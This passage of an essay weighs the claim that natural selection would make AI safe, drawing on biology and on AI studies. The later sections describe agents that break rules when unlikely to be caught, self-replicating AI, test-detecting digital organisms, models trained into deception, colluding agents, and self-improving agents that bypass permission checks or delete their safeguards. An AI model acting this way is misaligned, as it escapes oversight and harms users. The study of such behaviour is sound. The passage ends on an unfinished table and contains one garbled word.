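Critics replied that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not the number of copies. By that standard people do badly, because many of them knowingly have fewer children than they could. Cannell answered that a gene could then score perfectly by spreading to every member of a species while the population fell from a million to ten, which anyone would call a failure. His critics said that selection does work like this, and that extinction is a failure only by some other standard. They also objected that misalignment becomes impossible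 by definition if we treat an extreme outcome as the goal of the process that produced it.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count.

| Measure | How humans have done |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Extremely well |
| Total body mass | Extremely well, but behind cattle |
| Spreading one's own genes when able to | Often badly, and by choice |
| Newborns who reach adulthood | Badly until the arrival of modern public health |
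| How long the species has lasted | Too early to say |

The comparison with cattle came from a commenter who thought total body mass was a good measure of evolutionary success. Cattle come out ahead because people breed them for food. By this measure they are among the most successful mammals in history, even though people slaughter them, and that should make anyone who relies on premise 3 uncomfortable.

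A related argument does not depend on genes. On this view, natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, including tools, ideas and rocks. Humanity might spread to other stars and last for a very long time, so it may be doing remarkably well by that standard, however few children people have. Some critics called this group selection under another name. Others pointed out that surviving helps with almost any goal, so it is hardly surprising that people want to survive. The strongest reply is that, if the argument is right, it suggests that AI systems will become good at surviving, which is quite different from doing what people want.

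### Which level matters for AI

Similar levels exist in AI, but the comparison with biology is loose.

| Level in AI | Nearest match in biology | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | An episode in an animal's life | The user may bear the harm |
| One deployed copy | An organism | Replacing it costs almost nothing |
| A model | A clone of identical cells | Its developer can change or withdraw it |
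| A developer | A group, or a breeder | It can foresee harm and answers to courts |
| The industry | A larger branch | Rivals copy one another's methods directly |
| The people affected | None | They are not part of the lineage |

Someone who asks an agent about the dose of a medicine needs that conversation to be safe. Deleting the agent later does not help them, and neither do the good answers that millions of other users got. A regulator needs to know how often a model harms people, who those people are, and whether one fault could affect many services at once. Humanity needs to survive and remain able to correct its mistakes. None of them needs the AI industry to be hard to shut down. An industry that replaced every withdrawn agent within hours would be very robust in the lineage sense, and for the same reason regulators would struggle to stop it if it became dangerous.

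Premise 3 is therefore true for someone who only wants AI systems to exist in a hundred years, but mostly false for users, regulators and humanity.

The problem is worse when individuals are easy to replace. A cod can lose nearly all its young and still leave descendants, because each egg takes so little energy to produce. People invest far more in each child, and a much larger share of their children survived even before modern medicine. Copies of an AI model are closer to cod eggs in this respect, so selection among agents gives little reason to expect each copy to be safe. Unlike organisms, copies also start out identical. If none of them varies, selection has no differences to act on, and every copy has the same faults. The *E. coli* in steady growth were in a similar position, and ampicillin killed all of them.

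Competition among developers is probably the best case for relying on selection, because a company that harms its customers may lose them. It works reasonably well for some products, but customers have to notice the harm, trace it to the product and have a better alternative before the damage is too great. Competition also does little for people who never chose to use the product. If an agent helps a thief empty a stranger's bank account, the developer may not lose any customers.

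## The controls that living things evolved, and what happens where they fail

In living systems, as in markets, one member can gain by harming others. A cell can multiply in ways that harm its body, a worker bee can lay her own eggs in the hive, and a bacterium can live on a plant's sugar and give nothing back. Bodies, hives and plants have all evolved ways to limit this. That counts against premise 4, that life has lasted without needing any controls.

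Living things have controls that nobody planned. *Nature Does Not Need a Governance Department* argues that nature has no "bureaucratic" governance but does have "embedded" governance, meaning controls built into organisms and into the ways they deal with one another. A participant in the forum thread posted this reply on 31 March 2026, having written it with the help of an AI. It names DNA proofreading, policing among insects and the sanctions that plants impose on bacteria. It gives no figures, but biologists have measured all three.

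### Copying DNA

A human cell has to copy about six billion letters of DNA before it divides. The copying enzyme pairs each new letter with the one on the old strand and gets about one in 100,000 wrong. A wrong letter fits badly and slows the enzyme down. In a step called proofreading, the loose end of the new strand then tends to slip into a second site on the enzyme, which cuts off the wrong letter so that another can be added. Other proteins check the finished stretch for mismatched pairs. When they find one, they remove part of the new strand, and the cell fills the gap.

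| Stage | Typical error rate | Errors per cell division |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of letter | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| After proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 600 |
| After mismatch repair | 1 in 1 billion, or better | 6 or fewer |

All this accuracy takes energy. Cells use a related method, kinetic proofreading, when they build proteins. If one check lets through one wrong molecule in 100, a second independent check reduces that to one in 10,000. But the cell must use energy between the two checks, because otherwise molecules could enter at the second stage without passing the first. *Nature Does Not Need a Governance Department* points out that this undermines the forum author's claim that nature finds the working solution that uses the fewest resources.

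According to the reply, proofreading exists because doing without it does too much harm in the long run. That is doubtful, since selection responds only to what helps now. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started growing 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Over the first 50,000 generations, six of them developed defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates, typically about a hundredfold. Cells with faulty repair were more likely to acquire a useful mutation, and when they did, the faulty repair gene spread along with it. In at least one population, selection later favored mutations that brought the rate partway back down, because harmful mutations had become a heavier burden.

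### Stopping cancer

Some damage escapes repair, and a damaged cell may start to multiply without limit. One of the main defences is p53, a protein made from the gene TP53. When a cell's DNA is damaged, p53 builds up and stops the cell from dividing. If the damage is too severe to repair, p53 can trigger programmed cell death, in which the cell's own enzymes take it apart and neighbouring cells absorb the pieces. About half of people who inherit one faulty copy of TP53 develop cancer by the age of 40.

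Cell suicide can evolve in a body because all the cells descend from one fertilised egg, so a cell that dies to protect the body usually protects copies of its own genes. It is harder to explain in single-celled organisms. *The Meaning of Death*, a review of the question in parasites, warns that competition between individuals usually destroys the benefits of cooperation. Cell suicide can still evolve if the cells live in well-separated groups of close relatives. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* describes a test of this with two engineered strains of *E. coli*. One strain bursts when it meets an antibiotic and releases an enzyme that breaks the drug down. The drug also kills the other strain, which releases no enzyme and so benefits from the first strain's enzyme only when the two live together.

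Large animals need stronger defences against cancer because they have more cells that could go wrong. If each cell becomes cancerous with a small probability q, an animal with N cells gets cancer with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

A person has roughly a thousand times as many cells as a mouse. If a mouse had a 5 per cent chance of cancer and human cells were equally prone to it, a person would be almost certain to get it, even without allowing for our longer lives. The epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed in the 1970s that human cancer rates are nowhere near this high, and biologists now call the puzzle Peto's paradox. Recent surveys of many species find somewhat more cancer in larger animals, but the increase is far smaller than their number of cells would predict.

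Elephants' resistance to cancer seems to come partly from their genes. Lisa Abegglen, Joshua Schiffman and colleagues reported in 2015 that African elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, where humans have one. They estimated from zoo records that just under 5 per cent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. When they irradiated blood cells, about 15 per cent of the eleph并 cells self-destructed, twice the share of human cells. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, and biologists still disagree about how many of them do anything.

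The body's controls on cancer are one of the best examples a defender of unguided selection could choose, because no engineer planned them and they seem to work very well. But selection weakens with age, and so does the protection these controls provide. The median age at cancer diagnosis in the United States is about 67, long after most people have finished having children.

### Immune systems

A body must also fight microbes that evolve much faster than it does. Vertebrates partly solve this problem by generating defences at random. Each new T cell, a type of white blood cell, shuffles a few stretches of DNA to build a receptor that no gene specifies in advance. Many of these receptors would be useless, and others would make the cell attack the body itself. The thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, therefore tests the cells before releasing them, and more than 95 per cent die there. If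 a released cell later meets a microbe that fits its receptor, it multiplies, and some of its descendants remain for years in case the microbe returns.

Some immune cells that attack the body pass the test that should remove them, and between 5 and 10 per cent of people have an autoimmune disease. The immune system also misses some threats. Tasmanian devils carry a contagious cancer that spreads when they bite one another's faces. The tumour cells hide the surface markers that would identify them as foreign, so the bitten animal's immune system seldom attacks them. The species has lost most of its population since biologists first noticed the disease in 1996. Selection would be expected to favour resistance, and some devils now show signs of it, but only after many others died.

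### Policing in hives and sanctions in roots

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker passes on half of her genes to a son, while a brother carries only a quarter of them, so she would gain by replacing the queen's sons with her own. But other workers find the eggs and eat them. Only about one worker in a thousand has active ovaries, and workers' sons make up roughly 0.1 per cent of adult males.

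Their reason has to do with the queen's mates. If she mated with n males, the share of a worker's genes that she can expect to find in another worker's son is on average

1/8 + 1/(4n)

If a honeybee queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8. This is higher than her relatedness to a brother, which is 1/4, so workers have no genetic reason to remove one another's eggs. If the queen mates with ten males, the 3/8 falls to an average of 0.15, and a worker passes on more of her genes if the colony raises the queen's sons instead. Honeybee queens usually mate with more than ten males. Removing other workers' eggs, known as worker policing, makes the hive more orderly, but it evolved because it helps the workers that do it pass on their genes. In many stingless bees, whose queens usually mate only once, workers produce a good share of the males, and these species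 have survived too.

Policing can fail badly when a new kind of cheat arrives. Cape honeybee workers, from the far south of Africa, can lay female eggs without mating. In 1990 beekeepers moved some Cape bees north, into the range of another subspecies. The local workers failed to remove many of the newcomers' eggs, which hatched into clones that laid more eggs and did little work. The invaded colonies died, and the clones moved on to others. These clones all descend from a single worker and have destroyed tens of thousands of colonies.

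Plants face a similar problem with rhizobia, bacteria that live in lumps on the roots of soybeans and other legumes. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, so a bacterium that stopped could use more for its own growth. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested how soybean plants respond by replacing the air around some of the lumps with a mixture that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria there could fix very little. Those bacteria reproduced about half as much as the rest, apparently because the plant cut their supply of oxygen.

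People may have weakened this control without noticing. In a later study, Kiers and colleagues compared six soybean varieties from about 60 years of breeding. When the soil held both helpful and unhelpful bacteria, the older varieties came closer to their potential. Breeders had been selecting for yield in fertilised fields, where a plant that tolerates idle bacteria loses very little. Even guided selection can therefore weaken a safeguard if the people directing it don't measure that safeguard.

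### How selection can destroy a population

Selection does not always produce a control in time, and sometimes it favours the trait that a control would need to prevent. The extreme result is evolutionary suicide, in which adaptation leaves a healthy population unable to survive. Kalle Parvinen's review *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) offers this as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinction, that a species could not keep up with a changing environment.

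A simple model shows how the danger can stay hidden. Suppose that a share x of a population cooperates to make food available to everyone. Each cheat leaves 0.4 + 1.6x offspring on average, and each cooperator leaves 10 per cent fewer because cooperating takes effort. If everyone cooperates, each individual leaves 1.8 offspring and the population grows quickly. But cheats always leave more offspring than cooperators, so their share rises. If they start at 1 per cent, they take about 47 generations to reach 60 per cent, and someone who watched only the size of the population would see no decline until then. Once nearly everyone cheats, each individual leaves about 0.4 offspring, and a population of a million dies out in about 15 generations.

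According to *Approaches to Macroevolution*, selection in the wild may have favoured large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals, although each of these can make a species more likely to die out. Self-fertilisation lets a plant pass on more copies of its genes. An ordinary plant passes on one copy of a gene through its own seed and, on average, one through pollen that fertilises another plant. A plant that fertilises its own seeds passes on two copies through each seed and can still pass on a third through pollen. Its descendants lose much of the variety that might help them survive a change in conditions, but selection within the species acts on the immediate advantage. The evidence for these cases is only suggestive, because nobody can rerun a lineage's history without the trait.

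### Experiments with cheating bacteria

Biologists can run that kind of experiment with bacteria. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into tough spores, and many of the others die. Some mutants produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed several of these cheating strains with normal cells, one strain at a time, and put each mixture through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. They counted both types after every phase. Some cheats became common and did little damage. Others made the population crash but survived. In some mixtures the cheats died out and the normal cells recovered, while in others the whole population went extinct. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation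 by microorganisms* reports that later laboratory work has repeatedly found cheats spreading quickly in this species, sometimes with crashes and extinctions.

One crash ended differently, with the evolution of a strain that could make fruiting bodies again. A cheating strain that differed from its cooperative ancestor by 14 mutations had brought its population down, and the new strain, named "phoenix", arose from the few survivors. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* traces the recovery to a change in a single letter of DNA, which switched off a molecule that had been blocking development. A defender of unguided selection can fairly cite this as a repair that nobody designed, but it came after most of the population had died, and it depended on the right mutation appearing before the survivors died too.

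Hostile partners can be more dangerous than cheats. La Fortezza and Velicer (2021), in *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution*, started 64 populations of *Myxococcus*, most of which had to form fruiting bodies alongside a partner strain. Sixteen of the 24 populations whose partners attacked them died out, compared with only one of the other 40, which included 24 with cheats. However, the researchers killed the partners with an antibiotic after each round and added fresh ones, so the cheats could not build up as they had in the 2003 experiment. The populations living with cheats did lose much of their ability to cooperate, and by the tenth round they formed only a fifth as many fruiting bodies as the populations that had survived hostile partners.

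*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can cause lung infections, provides a cleaner demonstration of collapse. In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) grew it in a vessel with a steady flow of fresh liquid. The outflow carried cells away at a constant rate, so a population that grew more slowly than that rate would disappear. The cells' only food was protein that had to be digested outside the cell by enzymes they released, and any cell nearby could use the result. Cooperating cells alone sustained a dense population, but the population collapsed completely once cheats, which fed without contributing enzymes, had spread. Lynn and her colleagues say there had been little experimental evidence for this outcome.

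Such collapses may be rare outside the laboratory, because cells there seldom live in well-stirred liquid. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* reports a model in which some cells stick to a surface and form a film. The simulations covered only conditions in which cooperators could thrive when no cheats were present. After cheats arrived, cooperators and cheats coexisted stably in 74.2 per cent of the simulations, the cheats disappeared in 13.1 per cent, and the whole population collapsed in 0.056 per cent.

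Bacteria have also evolved controls. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes a strain of *Myxococcus* that evolved after cheats had exploited its ancestors for many generations, and that holds cheats back, probably with a toxin. *Pseudomonas* cells produce cyanide, and cheats lack the enzyme that would protect them from it. But these controls can be fragile. *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* found that losing one regulatory gene was enough to destabilize cooperation in a common laboratory strain.

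### Bacteria that poison themselves

A population can destroy itself even without cheats. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* in liquid with 1 per cent glucose. As the cells fed, they released acids that lowered the pH from 7 to about 4, a level they could not survive. The population grew rapidly, then suddenly began to die, and after 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

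To check that acid was the cause, the researchers added a buffer, a substance that resists changes in pH. A little buffer slowed the deaths, and a larger amount prevented them. With an intermediate amount, small starting populations survived, while large ones acidified the liquid quickly and died. When the researchers moved a hundredth of each of these intermediate-buffer cultures into fresh liquid every day, the populations swung between high and low densities.

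The bacteria survived when the researchers held them back, either by giving them less sugar or by adding a moderate dose of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, any of which would have killed them at a higher dose. These limits protected the bacteria from their own success, but the bacteria had not evolved them. The result may therefore only partly support the forum post *AI Systems Have No Hunger*, which describes the balance of nature as a "dynamic stalemate" in which selfish strategies limit one another.

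Ratzke and colleagues also screened 119 strains from soil and tested those that changed the pH most. Of the 21 they charted, five died with little buffer and grew with more, and another four grew better with more. Five of 21 is a high proportion, but the researchers had picked the likeliest candidates, and five is only about 4 per cent of the original 119. Soil resists changes in pH slightly less than their liquid did, so strains could also kill themselves this way in nature, but nobody has shown how often they do.

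This was ecological suicide, because the bacteria died within a day from what they did to their surroundings, without having to evolve. Whether it was also evolutionary suicide depends on how the behaviour arose. Ratzke and colleagues leave that question to future work, but speculate that a cell which consumes glucose quickly outgrows more restrained neighbours, even though the fast consumption kills them all. They also mention a safeguard that some bacteria have evolved. Normal *Burkholderia* cells sense how crowded they are and switch to a different metabolism before their waste can kill them, while mutants that cannot sense crowding die.

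### The Great Oxidation Event

In the Great Oxidation Event, cyanobacteria polluted the planet with oxygen. These microbes had evolved a way to use sunlight to split water, a practically unlimited raw material, and they released the leftover oxygen as waste. For a long time, iron and volcanic gases absorbed this oxygen before it could build up in the air. Oxygen readily forms reactive molecules that damage DNA and proteins, and many microbes of the time probably had little protection against them.

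Nobody knows how many organisms or species died in this episode, although popular accounts often call it the first mass extinction and some say that it killed nearly everything alive. Microbes of that age left few fossils, and those fossils seldom show which species they belonged to. The change was also slow enough for many lineages to adapt or retreat to places without oxygen, such as deep mud, where their descendants still live. The firmest evidence of a great decline comes from the end of the episode. In 2019 Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues inferred from minerals about two billion years old that the amount of new living matter produced each year had fallen by more than 80 per cent. However, they attributed the fall to a shortage of nutrients, and it doesn't show how many organisms died.

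Even without a death toll, the event shows which controls selection produced and which it didn't. The cells that oxygen harmed had to adapt to it. They evolved enzymes that neutralize its by-products, and some of their descendants, including us, came to depend on the gas. But nothing evolved to stop cyanobacteria from releasing it, because a cell that released less would have had less energy and fewer offspring, while the harm was spread across all living things.

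### What it costs to evolve a safeguard

After conceding that nature has governance, the forum author argued in *AI Systems Have No Hunger* that proofreading, policing and sanctions are local, built in and unplanned, and that they exist "because the alternative is extinction". He compared them to the eye, which nobody designed either. This argument is much better than the original one because it accepts that controls are necessary and claims only that selection can supply them.

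Selection can clearly produce effective controls, such as DNA copying accurate to one letter in a billion. But species can sometimes survive without them. Stingless bees manage without much policing, and Lenski's bacteria are still growing with damaged repair systems. A control spreads when its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals do, whether or not the species would have died without it. We mostly can't observe the cases in which a species did need a control to survive, because the species that failed to evolve one are gone.

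We can estimate how many individuals die while selection spreads a safeguard through a population. Suppose a population stays at one million and a hazard kills 1 per cent of its unprotected members in each generation before they can reproduce. One individual carries a mutation that protects it completely. If chance doesn't eliminate the mutation early on, it takes about 1,400 generations to spread to half the population. By then the hazard has killed about 13 million individuals. A hazard a tenth as deadly would kill about as many, because the mutation would take ten times as long to spread. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1957 that the total depends mainly on how rare the mutation is at the start. An engineer who understood what caused the first few deaths could give everyone the same protection and prevent nearly all the rest.

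Selection also can't favour a defence against a hazard until a population encounters it. American chestnuts had survived for millions of years without exposure to a fungus that reached New York on imported Asian trees around 1900. They had no effective defence, and the fungus killed some four billion of them within about 50 years. Asian chestnuts resist it because they evolved alongside it.

Selection would not produce every control that people want, even with unlimited time. It acts against a harm only if the harm lowers the reproduction of those who could prevent it, or of their relatives. It therefore does not act against most harms that come after the reproductive years or most that fall on outsiders, such as those the cyanobacteria caused. AI agents that lose coins for bad answers might well evolve some form of proofreading. Selection would not similarly favor protecting strangers unless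 somebody writes the rules so that strangers' losses also reduce the agents' balances.

### Safeguards on human intelligence

Humans are perhaps the most relevant case, because they are intelligent enough to do harm in ways that had no precedent in their evolution. In *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Baldi and Segerie observe that human intelligence has never been safe, since it has produced wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction. They ask what has restrained it, and find several layers of defence that roughly follow a person's life from before birth to adulthood, each with a rough counterpart in AI.

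| Layer | For people | For AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Empathy, aversion to harming others | Safer basic designs |
| Parental | Role models, guidance | Curated training data, human feedback |
| Constitutional | A short list of moral principles | Written principles for the model |
| Social | People watching one another | Agents monitoring other agents |
| Transparency | Explanations and arguments | Models whose reasoning people can inspect |
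| Legal | Detailed laws, professional codes | Detailed laws for AI |
| Enforcement | Police, prisons, armies | Monitoring, off switches |

Only the first layer comes directly from natural selection, which produced parental care in many species. People who saw a danger and tried to prevent it created most of the rest. Some of these controls developed gradually, as customs do, and a defender of unguided selection could argue that societies with bad controls tended to fail. But people still had to teach, enforce and amend the controls. Courts would have been much less necessary if evolved empathy had been enough.

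The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Baldi and Segerie point out themselves. Raising a person takes about two decades, while producing a leading AI model takes only about a year. AI systems can also be copied exactly, and the copies can share what they learn. But developers can control what their systems learn from much more finely than parents can. The list also gives little information about how well each layer works, and an off switch is much easier to describe than to build for a system that might resist it.

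Baldi and Segerie acknowledge that neither nature nor nurture has made human intelligence fully safe. They suggest that perhaps it should not be, because people need to remain able to fight new enemies, possibly including AI. That is a good reason not to make people completely docile, but it gives developers no reason to leave their AI systems equally able to fight.

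## What selection has done to AI systems so far

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could produce AI systems that fight for themselves, even if developers don't want them. This is almost the opposite of premise 5, that selection would do for AI what it did for life. Philosophers and biologists have since debated Hendrycks's argument, and researchers have put enough AI systems through some form of selection to test parts of it.

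### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks starts by claiming that competition among companies and armies will wear down safety measures, so selection will largely determine which AI agents spread. He also claims that selection tends to favour selfishness, which in an AI agent means pursuing its own interests with little regard for people.

In his main example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects not to be caught. It will therefore generally do better, and less successful companies will copy it. A careful developer cannot solve this alone, because less careful rivals will take its customers.

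The extra options are worth having only if people seldom catch the agent. Suppose that breaking a rule earns 10 when nobody notices and costs 100 when somebody does. If c is the chance of detection, the average gain is

10(1 − c) − 100c

which is positive only when c is below about 9 per cent. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on weak enforcement. He expects enforcement to weaken because a company that has gone months without having to correct an agent will stop paying people to check it.

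The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that this argument shifts between two meanings of natural selection. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, pass on their features and succeed to different degrees, but so do dogs, and breeders have made many dogs meek by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. On this view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which models to train, release and retire, so AI is domesticated in the same technical sense as a dog. It would go feral if it began to copy itself without supervision, and in that case they share Hendrycks's fears.

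They stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also consider an AI that works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They point out that such a system would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain its selfishness. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it should not reassure users much, because ordinary training might make the system selfish instead.

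### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the dispute reached the journal *PNAS*, where the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components and learning rules can evolve. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. This is close to the difference between guided and unguided selection.

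The three doubt that domestication is a reassuring precedent. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait made them harder to control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might make them harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that a million AI programs are copying themselves across the internet, and 100 of them have a heritable trait that helps them hide. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary programs and half of those with the trait. After three clean-ups, 13 or 14 programs are left, and all but about one of them have the trait, so their copies will be much harder to remove.

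Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example is limited because a chess program can only choose moves, and choosing better ones gives it no influence over the people who run it. An agent that can send email and spend money may gain such influence as it improves.

Boudry has a better reply to the objection that nobody controls reproduction centrally once a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy and alter. He answers that thousands of people bred dogs and crops in the Middle Ages without a central programme, and they were still breeders. On this view, someone who selects a model for its ability to get past spam filters is a breeder with bad intentions. Boudry is probably right to call such people breeders, but this does little to support premise 5, since people can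 suffer just as much from a system that somebody bred to be harmful.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, tests the new version and may keep it as a parent for later ones. The *PNAS* paper presents the machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. But these human criteria did not preserve all of the machine's safeguards. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) notes that the machine removed the logging that its own detector of made-up results relied on.

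Boudry then sent *PNAS* a shorter version of his case, arguing that the paper had overstated how close the danger was. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) made three main points. First, breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 will miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will fail about ten times a day. Second, deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training. Third, AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other machines to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues accept that this behaviour did not evolve, but say that it makes an ecosystem possible.

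In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders managed for thousands of years by looking at their animals, without knowing anything about genes. He also argued that a language model only appears to deceive, because its future does not depend on whether anyone believes it. The point about its future holds within a single conversation, but less clearly in training, where developers reinforce the answers that evaluators prefer. If evaluators approve of misleading answers, training can make those answers more common, whether or not the model has any interests.

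Both sides nevertheless agree that selection without human supervision is dangerous, which is the point that matters most to premise 5. Boudry also supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The two sides still dispute how close we are to unsupervised selection, whether people can select for intelligence without losing control, and how bad a failure would be. Boudry expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He accepts that human hunters drove many large mammals extinct, but replies that feral AIs, unlike those hunters, would face well-behaved AIs on our side.

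Nobody has said how to measure whether selection on AI systems is closer to a breeder's choices or to natural selection in an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking for five properties: the system can start new copies of itself, changes persist from one version to the next, something generates variation, something selects among the variants, and the system has access to resources such as cloud computers. They would also require developers to record which systems descend from which, and ban agents from acquiring computing power on their own. If the forum's coin platform copied and altered its successful agents, those agents would have at least persistence, variation and selection.

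### Programs that found loopholes

Unguided selection among programs is more than thirty years old. Around 1990 the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, without anyone scoring them. His first program had 80 instructions, but selection soon produced parasites of about 45, which had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Tierra as a whole was quite durable, even though programs in it exploited one another.

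When people do set a criterion, evolving programs often meet it in ways that miss its purpose. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected such cases from dozens of researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Karl Sims wanted virtual creatures that could walk or run, and scored them on speed. Some evolved into tall towers that briefly gained speed by falling over. In another case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether its output was in order. The evolved repair passed by returning an empty list every time, since an empty list has no items to be out of order.

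Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. As a safety check, his system moved each new mutant to a separate test environment, measured its copying speed and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds levelled off for a while, then began to climb again. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs. Ofria changed those inputs to match the normal ones. The organisms then evolved to copy faster only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed the test. An organism that copied faster half the time would have a one-in-two chance of passing a single test, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten in a row.

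Ofria had set the criterion for the test, but the organisms still multiplied by copying themselves, so selection favoured any that could pass the test without copying themselves more slowly. Lehman and colleagues collected stories that were surprising, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often such loopholes appear. It does show that loopholes can appear in very simple programs that have no intelligence or intentions.

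### Models that competed for sales, votes and profit

Language models have found similar gaps when an audience sets the criterion. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated an audience by playing different people, comparing competing texts and choosing a winner. El and Zou then trained the models on the audience's preferences.

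| Contest | Gain from training | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6% |

These harms appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so the largest may partly reflect a low starting point, and a simulated audience may be easier to fool than real customers. But both can probably judge a claim's appeal more easily than its truth. El and Zou chose to reward winning, and the audience decided what won. The coin platform in the forum proposal would work similarly, with other agents as the audience.

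Competitors can also harm customers by cooperating. *Institutional AI* (2026) put language-model agents in charge of rival firms deciding how much to produce. If every firm limits production, prices rise and all of them profit at the customers' expense. The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. With no rules against it, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. Prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. A system that monitored the market and imposed penalties cut severe collusion to 5.6 per cent. The market's designers had made profit the measure of success, and only the penalties changed what was profitable.

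Selection sometimes favors cooperation too. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 language-model agents play a game in which each agent could give resources to another, which received twice the amount. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents could learn from the survivors' strategies. Groups built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over ten generations, while those built on GPT-4o did not. When the researchers let agents spend resources to punish others, the Claude groups did even better.

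Those models are long out of date, but the experiment is good evidence that selection among AI agents need not reward selfishness. However, the researchers set both the payoffs and the rule for survival, and the same rule gave opposite results with different models, so it is hard to know in advance whether a new population will cooperate. Cooperation also benefits people only if the agents are working toward something people want, and the colluding firms were not.

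### Agents that edit their own safeguards

Some agents now improve themselves between tasks by storing experience, writing new tools or revising their own instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that such changes can weaken safety even when nobody attacks the agent. One coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests before it began to draw on a memory of its earlier work, and only 54.4 per cent afterwards. Its designers had built the memory to help it complete tasks, and refusing requests does not serve that purpose.

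*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single shortcut can spread. Suppose a coding agent gets round a permission check and finishes its task. If it stores the workaround as a reusable skill and receives a high score, it may use the skill again in other work, and developers may later train a new model on records of that work. The new model can inherit the shortcut without having faced the original problem. Gong and colleagues suggest putting security checks into the selection step, so that a variant that breaks the rules cannot be selected just because it scores well. The paper is a survey, so it does not show how often this happens or how well the remedy works.

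A study by So and colleagues tested the selection step directly. They studied a language model's harness, the written instructions and rules that surround it. A self-improving agent proposes an edit to its harness, tries the old and new versions on a batch of tasks and keeps the new version if it meets some criterion. In one of their two settings, an assistant's notes contained login details for several people, and four written safeguards discouraged it from using the wrong person's details. One safeguard named the owner of each note, and another told the assistant to check the details against the user's own. With the model in the loop, either of these two was enough to keep misuse to at most 5 per cent of runs.

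As a result, the loop could delete a safeguard and almost nothing would change. An ordinary batch of 40 tasks contained about four with a trap. Even if a deletion raised misuse by the full 5 percentage points, four traps would reveal it only 19 per cent of the time. Such a deletion is "masked", as So and colleagues call it. In each of eight rounds, they proposed deleting one safeguard and compared several rules for deciding whether to accept the deletion.

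| The loop keeps an edit if | Loops that lost protection | Misuse when a weaker model takes over | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
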